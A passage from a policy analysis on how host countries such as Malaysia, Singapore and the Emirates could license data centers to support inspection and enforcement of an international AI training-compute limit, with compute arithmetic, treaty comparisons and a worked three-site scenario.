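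| Way to stop work | Orders to pause a training run | Suspending a license, lowering the permitted load or cutting power | Singapore normally has to give 14 days' notice |

Under the draft, every kind of training counts toward these thresholds, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Existing models have a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training. Scher and colleagues added this limit because developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the main threshold by mid-2025.

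These limits are very low by the standards of a modern data center. If the fictional 100-megawatt campus gets 40% of its B300s' rated 8-bit speed, it performs

35,700 × 5,000 trillion × 40% ≈ 7.1 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

At that rate, the campus reaches 10²² operations in under two and a half minutes and 10²⁴ in about four hours. An inspector who arrives 24 hours after a request would be about 20 hours too late to prevent a banned run. The draft therefore relies on continuous monitoring at declared sites and uses the 24-hour inspections mainly to look for undeclared ones. Singapore's 14 days' notice would be a bigger problem, because the campus could perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, more than four times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4.

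The draft's register would also cover much smaller sites than any host's license does. It would include any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and a single server with eight B300s exceeds that. Singapore's data center license starts at 3 megawatts, which can run well over 100 times that much computing power. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold partly because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. An agreement that covered only the largest training runs could start with the sites that hosts already license.

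### How licensing could help

Foreign inspectors can't lawfully enter a data center in Johor unless Malaysia lets them in. A license can settle the terms of entry before anyone suspects a violation. The tenant accepts inspections when it applies, which greatly weakens any later argument that its customers' contracts forbid them.

Access is especially important now because the technical alternatives aren't ready. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance:

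- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They expect a determined government could get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress on them. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that more access, such as physical inspections, can often make up for immature technology. A host country that controls physical access to data centers would therefore be most useful in an agreement's first years, and less useful once on-chip mechanisms can reliably verify how chips are used.

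A government could also admit inspectors under a law implementing a treaty, without licensing data centers. But it would still need a list of sites, a company responsible for each hall and a penalty for refusing entry, which together make up most of a licensing system.

Hosts can also provide information that doesn't come from the chip supplier. Nvidia's sales records are good evidence of who first bought a chip, but much weaker evidence of where it is now. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and that wide range shows how much the sales records miss. A host can check the records against customs entries, electricity readings and its own inspections.

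This second source is useful only if it is independent. If the supplier and the host both copy the tenant's declaration, their records will match even when the declaration is false, so the host has to collect at least some of the data itself.

The political argument for licensing is that it could give countries that don't make chips more influence over international limits. The MIRI draft treaty would give them little. Its Executive Council would start with only the United States and China, which could amend the treaty by agreement. Other members could make recommendations, but the council wouldn't have to adopt them. Malaysia, for example, would have to open its data centers under rules it had no vote on.

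Scher and colleagues expect that the council might later admit countries with "specific leverage over AI development". A host with several large campuses and the legal power to close them could claim to qualify, but this would probably give it only limited influence. Epoch AI summarized an estimate that all countries other than the United States and China together hold about 18% of AI compute. These countries could seriously weaken an agreement by staying out, but they couldn't dictate its terms.

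Host countries can also gain influence in more modest ways. The Washington think tank IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity to verify AI agreements. A host could offer a data center for a trial of the sensors and interception devices that Baker and colleagues describe, and make participation a condition of the site's license. The host would then have its own experts when negotiations began.

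It's hard to predict what host countries would do with more influence. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that research on middle powers has mostly covered AI governance in general, and much less the rules they have adopted for general-purpose AI.

### How licensing could get in the way

Host countries already measure data centers in incompatible ways, such as total power demand in Thailand and computing load in Singapore. A treaty body couldn't add these figures up to find the world's total computing power. Hosts could easily solve this problem by recording the model and number of chips, which would let them work out most of the other figures.

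Data laws are harder to reconcile with international inspections. Some hosts restrict foreign access to certain data, while the MIRI draft would have international inspectors examine a developer's training data and code. The draft would let inspectors review the data on site but forbid them to take storage devices away, which should satisfy a law against copies leaving the country. Inspectors would still need an exemption from any law that bars foreigners from reading the data at all.

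Developers might also move to countries with looser requirements. Training is easier to move than a chatbot service because no customer is waiting for an answer, so a delay of a fifth of a second doesn't matter. If Malaysia required reports on large training runs and a neighboring country didn't, a developer could rent chips there instead. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Gulf states are already using their energy and capital to attract developers.

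There is little evidence for this kind of movement. Johor's growth during Singapore's pause suggests that companies will cross a border for land and power, but it doesn't show that they would do so to avoid filing a report, which is a far smaller burden than a year's delay. A ban on the training run itself would be a much stronger reason to leave. The MIRI draft would make leaving harder by denying new chips to countries outside the agreement and requiring 14 days' notice before anyone moved existing ones. Neither rule would help much with a country that had filled its data centers with chips before refusing to join.

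The risk that developers will move to countries with looser licensing rules can also be a reason to support licensing. If no host requires reports, a developer can avoid reporting without moving. The danger comes from uneven licensing, and a treaty could reduce it by setting minimum conditions that every host must include in its licenses.

A host's own AI projects are a harder case. Singapore's law exempts government data centers on government premises, and other governments may want similar exceptions for military or intelligence work. A government that keeps the national register can also leave out one of its own data halls. Licensing can make such a false register look official, though it doesn't create the motive to hide a project.

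Other countries would have to find such a project themselves. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate sites with around 10,000 H100s, which would draw about 14 megawatts. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They would let sensitive sites use more automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less access. That might persuade a government to declare a military data center, although other members could see it as special treatment.

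Host rules could also spread chips among more owners. Since five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, a limit that covered them and the largest Chinese companies would cover most of the chips. A host that requires local majority ownership adds another company for the agreement to track. This is a good objection to caps on foreign ownership, but it hardly applies to reporting duties or inspection rights, which don't change who owns the chips. The host can also still control a local owner by giving it orders directly.

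The last danger is that a host seizes the chips. Chips lose value quickly, which normally makes them unattractive to seize, but this is much less reassuring when the concern is a single dangerous training run. The fictional campus could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 16 days, long before its chips became outdated.

One possible safeguard in the MIRI draft is a way for the Executive Council to disable chips remotely. This would reduce the danger from seizure, but few hosts would be happy to let Washington and Beijing switch off chips that their banks and hospitals depend on. Scher and colleagues also mention an option they leave out of the draft, in which countries would place important AI infrastructure in third countries that could confiscate it if a member withdrew. A middle power could then hold American and Chinese chips as a kind of security deposit. Both governments would have to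 trust the host, and investors would have to accept a legal right of seizure that they would normally try to negotiate away.

### Limits on one country and limits on everyone

The US rule of November 2026 depends on where a customer has its headquarters and how fast its chips are. A general training limit would depend on the total size of a run, whoever carried it out. The same activity can therefore be legal under one and banned under the other. A Chinese developer can rent 200 B300s in Thailand without its provider needing a US license. At 40% of their rated 8-bit speed, those chips would pass the MIRI draft's ban in

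10²⁴ ÷ (200 × 5,000 trillion × 40%) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

In the same 29 days, an American tenant on the same campus could use 30,000 B300s for a training run 150 times larger and still comply with the American rule.

A host country might support a treaty limiting AI compute while resisting another country's export controls. Malaysia objects to enforcing other countries' unilateral controls, but a treaty it had signed would be its own commitment. Such a treaty also wouldn't single out the Chinese customers who are thought to use about half of Malaysia's data center capacity, and most of them could keep running models that have already been trained.

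The United Arab Emirates has reasons to oppose international limits on AI compute. It won better access to chips as a close American partner, so it benefits when Washington decides access country by country. A general limit on training would also reduce the value of the 5-gigawatt campus planned in Abu Dhabi if developers intend to train their largest models there.

Export controls and an international agreement to limit AI training could apply at once. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, says he wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety and keep its export controls. Anthropic is one of the companies that such an agreement would bind. If both applied, a host country would have to check customers' ownership under the export rules and their training runs under the agreement.

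Chinese customers might suspect that the United States would use their training reports to enforce its export controls. That suspicion would be reasonable under the MIRI draft, because the treaty's technical body would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. Before collecting training reports, a host could reasonably insist on limits to how other governments use them.

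Baker and colleagues look for methods that could confirm compliance without exposing a company's models, data or code. They also suggest that good verification of how chips are used could replace some export bans that now cover whole countries. That would give a host like Malaysia a strong reason to help with the research.

### A six-month limit at three sites

Suppose the United States, China, Malaysia and the Emirates agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations for the next six months. That is about five times the estimate for GPT-4, and a hundred times the MIRI draft's threshold. The limit applies to three campuses the size of the fictional one:

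- In Texas, an American developer owns the chips.
- In Johor, the chips belong to an American tenant and a Chinese-owned tenant.
- In Abu Dhabi, the chips belong to G42, the Emirati AI group.

Suppose also that US law allows the government to give orders to American companies and their foreign subsidiaries. This is a big assumption, because the accord Trump announced in October with the leaders of six technology companies is voluntary, according to The Star.

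| Chips | Who can verify and stop a run without a host license | What a host license adds |
|---|---|---|
| American developer, Texas | The US government can do both | Nothing, if federal law already gives these powers |
| American tenant, Johor | The US government can demand records and order a stop, but needs Malaysia's consent to inspect | Malaysia can inspect the hall and order a stop itself |
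| Chinese-owned tenant, Johor | China can put pressure on the parent company, and the US can threaten the supply of new chips | Malaysia can inspect and stop the run without relying on either |
| G42, Abu Dhabi | The Emirati government can probably stop it informally, and the US can threaten its chip approval | The Emirates gets formal powers, but other countries may still want their own inspectors |

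Licensing is most useful for the Chinese-owned tenant in Johor. Without a license, the United States would have to trust the Chinese government to stop that company, and threatening to withhold chips next year would do little to stop a training run that will finish in 16 days. Licensing adds the least when the tenant is American, since the US government already has jurisdiction over the company.

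The Abu Dhabi site shows the limits of licensing. G42 is so important to the country's AI plans that other governments might not accept an Emirati regulator's word that the company had stopped. International inspectors would help more than a stricter license. If G42 became an American company, as the terms of its current US chip approval encourage, Washington could also give it orders.

A developer could also divide a training run among the three sites. If each site performed 5 × 10²⁵ operations, each operator would report half the permitted amount, but the finished model would have used 1.5 times the limit. Slow connections between continents make this kind of training difficult, but a host country that monitors only its own site can't rule it out. To detect it, each report would have to identify the developer and the model, and someone would have to add up the reports from all three countries.

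Stopping a run without shutting down everything else is difficult too. Cutting the power is fastest, but the same campus may be running models for hospitals and banks. Lowering the campus's permitted load, as Singapore's regulator can do, would be a poor substitute. At full speed the campus could perform about 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations in six months, so the host would have to reduce it to 9% of capacity to be sure it stayed within the limit.

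A better method is to slow the network between the chips. Chips exchange far more data when training a large model than when running a finished one, so chips linked by slow cables could still serve customers but couldn't train a model together efficiently. Scher and colleagues include such restrictions in their draft, based on the algorithms of 2025. The method may work less well against reinforcement learning, because much of its computing goes into generating answers, which looks like ordinary use. The host would also need the legal authority to alter a tenant's network, which a power utility doesn't have.

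Timing may be the best argument for setting up licenses early. The MIRI draft gives countries 120 days to complete their registers, which is about two-thirds of a six-month limit. Singapore's licensing system will have taken about 16 months to set up, so a host that started from nothing when a six-month limit was announced would probably finish after it expired.

For such a short limit, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates matter mainly as places where American or Chinese developers could continue their work. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, they thought the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. If the limit lasted a decade, the hosts' own companies would matter much more, and so would the powers to inspect them.

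### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The usual model for inspecting AI data centers is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections, called safeguards. As Scher and colleagues explain, each country's agreement with the agency sets out the details, so what inspectors may do depends on the host's consent.

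That consent is much firmer than an invitation the host can quietly withdraw. A country agrees in advance to declare its material and admit inspectors, and the agency then watches continuously. It monitors more than 700 facilities and uses over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. In 144 countries, inspectors can also look for material the government hasn't declared.

A host country can still refuse international inspections. In 1993, after intelligence pointed to undeclared plutonium, the IAEA asked for a special inspection in North Korea. North Korea refused and later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors never got the access they wanted, but the refusal was a warning to other governments. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could likewise presume a violation when a country won't cooperate, and treat the refusal as a breach in its own right. A host license would help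 show who was responsible. If it gave the host a clear right to enter the tenant's data hall, the host couldn't blame the tenant for keeping inspectors out.

The number of sites also looks manageable if inspections cover only large ones. Richardson and colleagues found 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, which is close to the number of facilities the IAEA monitors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters and designing the visits to protect trade secrets. The MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100s would cover far more sites, although Scher and colleagues would require owners to move small clusters into larger buildings.

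The nuclear treaty also gives countries access to civilian nuclear technology in return for accepting inspections. Members of the MIRI coalition would similarly be able to buy and use AI chips. For a middle power that makes no chips, access to them may be more persuasive than a seat on a council.

The comparison with nuclear safeguards works less well for the countries with the most AI compute to inspect. The nuclear treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, and doesn't require them to accept the safeguards it imposes on other members. An AI agreement with the same exception would leave out about 82% of the world's AI compute. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates would have good reason to refuse inspections that American and Chinese data centers didn't face.

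During the Cold War, the Soviet Union objected to inspections on its territory, so the arms agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. This worked because satellites could count missile launchers. Satellites can also find a large data center and its power lines, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a model or answering customers' questions. An AI agreement would therefore depend more on the host country's consent than those treaties did.

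Violations would also have to be detected faster for AI than for nuclear material. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of the most weapons-ready material within about a month. The fictional campus could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in half that time, and its tenant could switch from permitted work to banned training without moving any equipment. Cameras and seals would show that the chips were still in their racks, but not what they were computing.

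Ownership also differs. A domestic company usually runs a country's nuclear power plant, so the government that consents to inspections can also order the operator to cooperate. On the fictional campus, Malaysia could consent while an American tenant held the code, a customer in a third country held the training data, and both claimed trade secrecy. Inspectors could enter the building with Malaysia's consent, but they would still need the tenant and its customer to show them what the chips were doing.

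A country can return or destroy nuclear material it shouldn't have, and inspectors can measure what is left, whereas a developer can copy a trained AI model to another country within hours. If inspectors discover a banned training run after it has finished, Malaysia can close the data hall and seize the chips, but it may have no way to recover the model.
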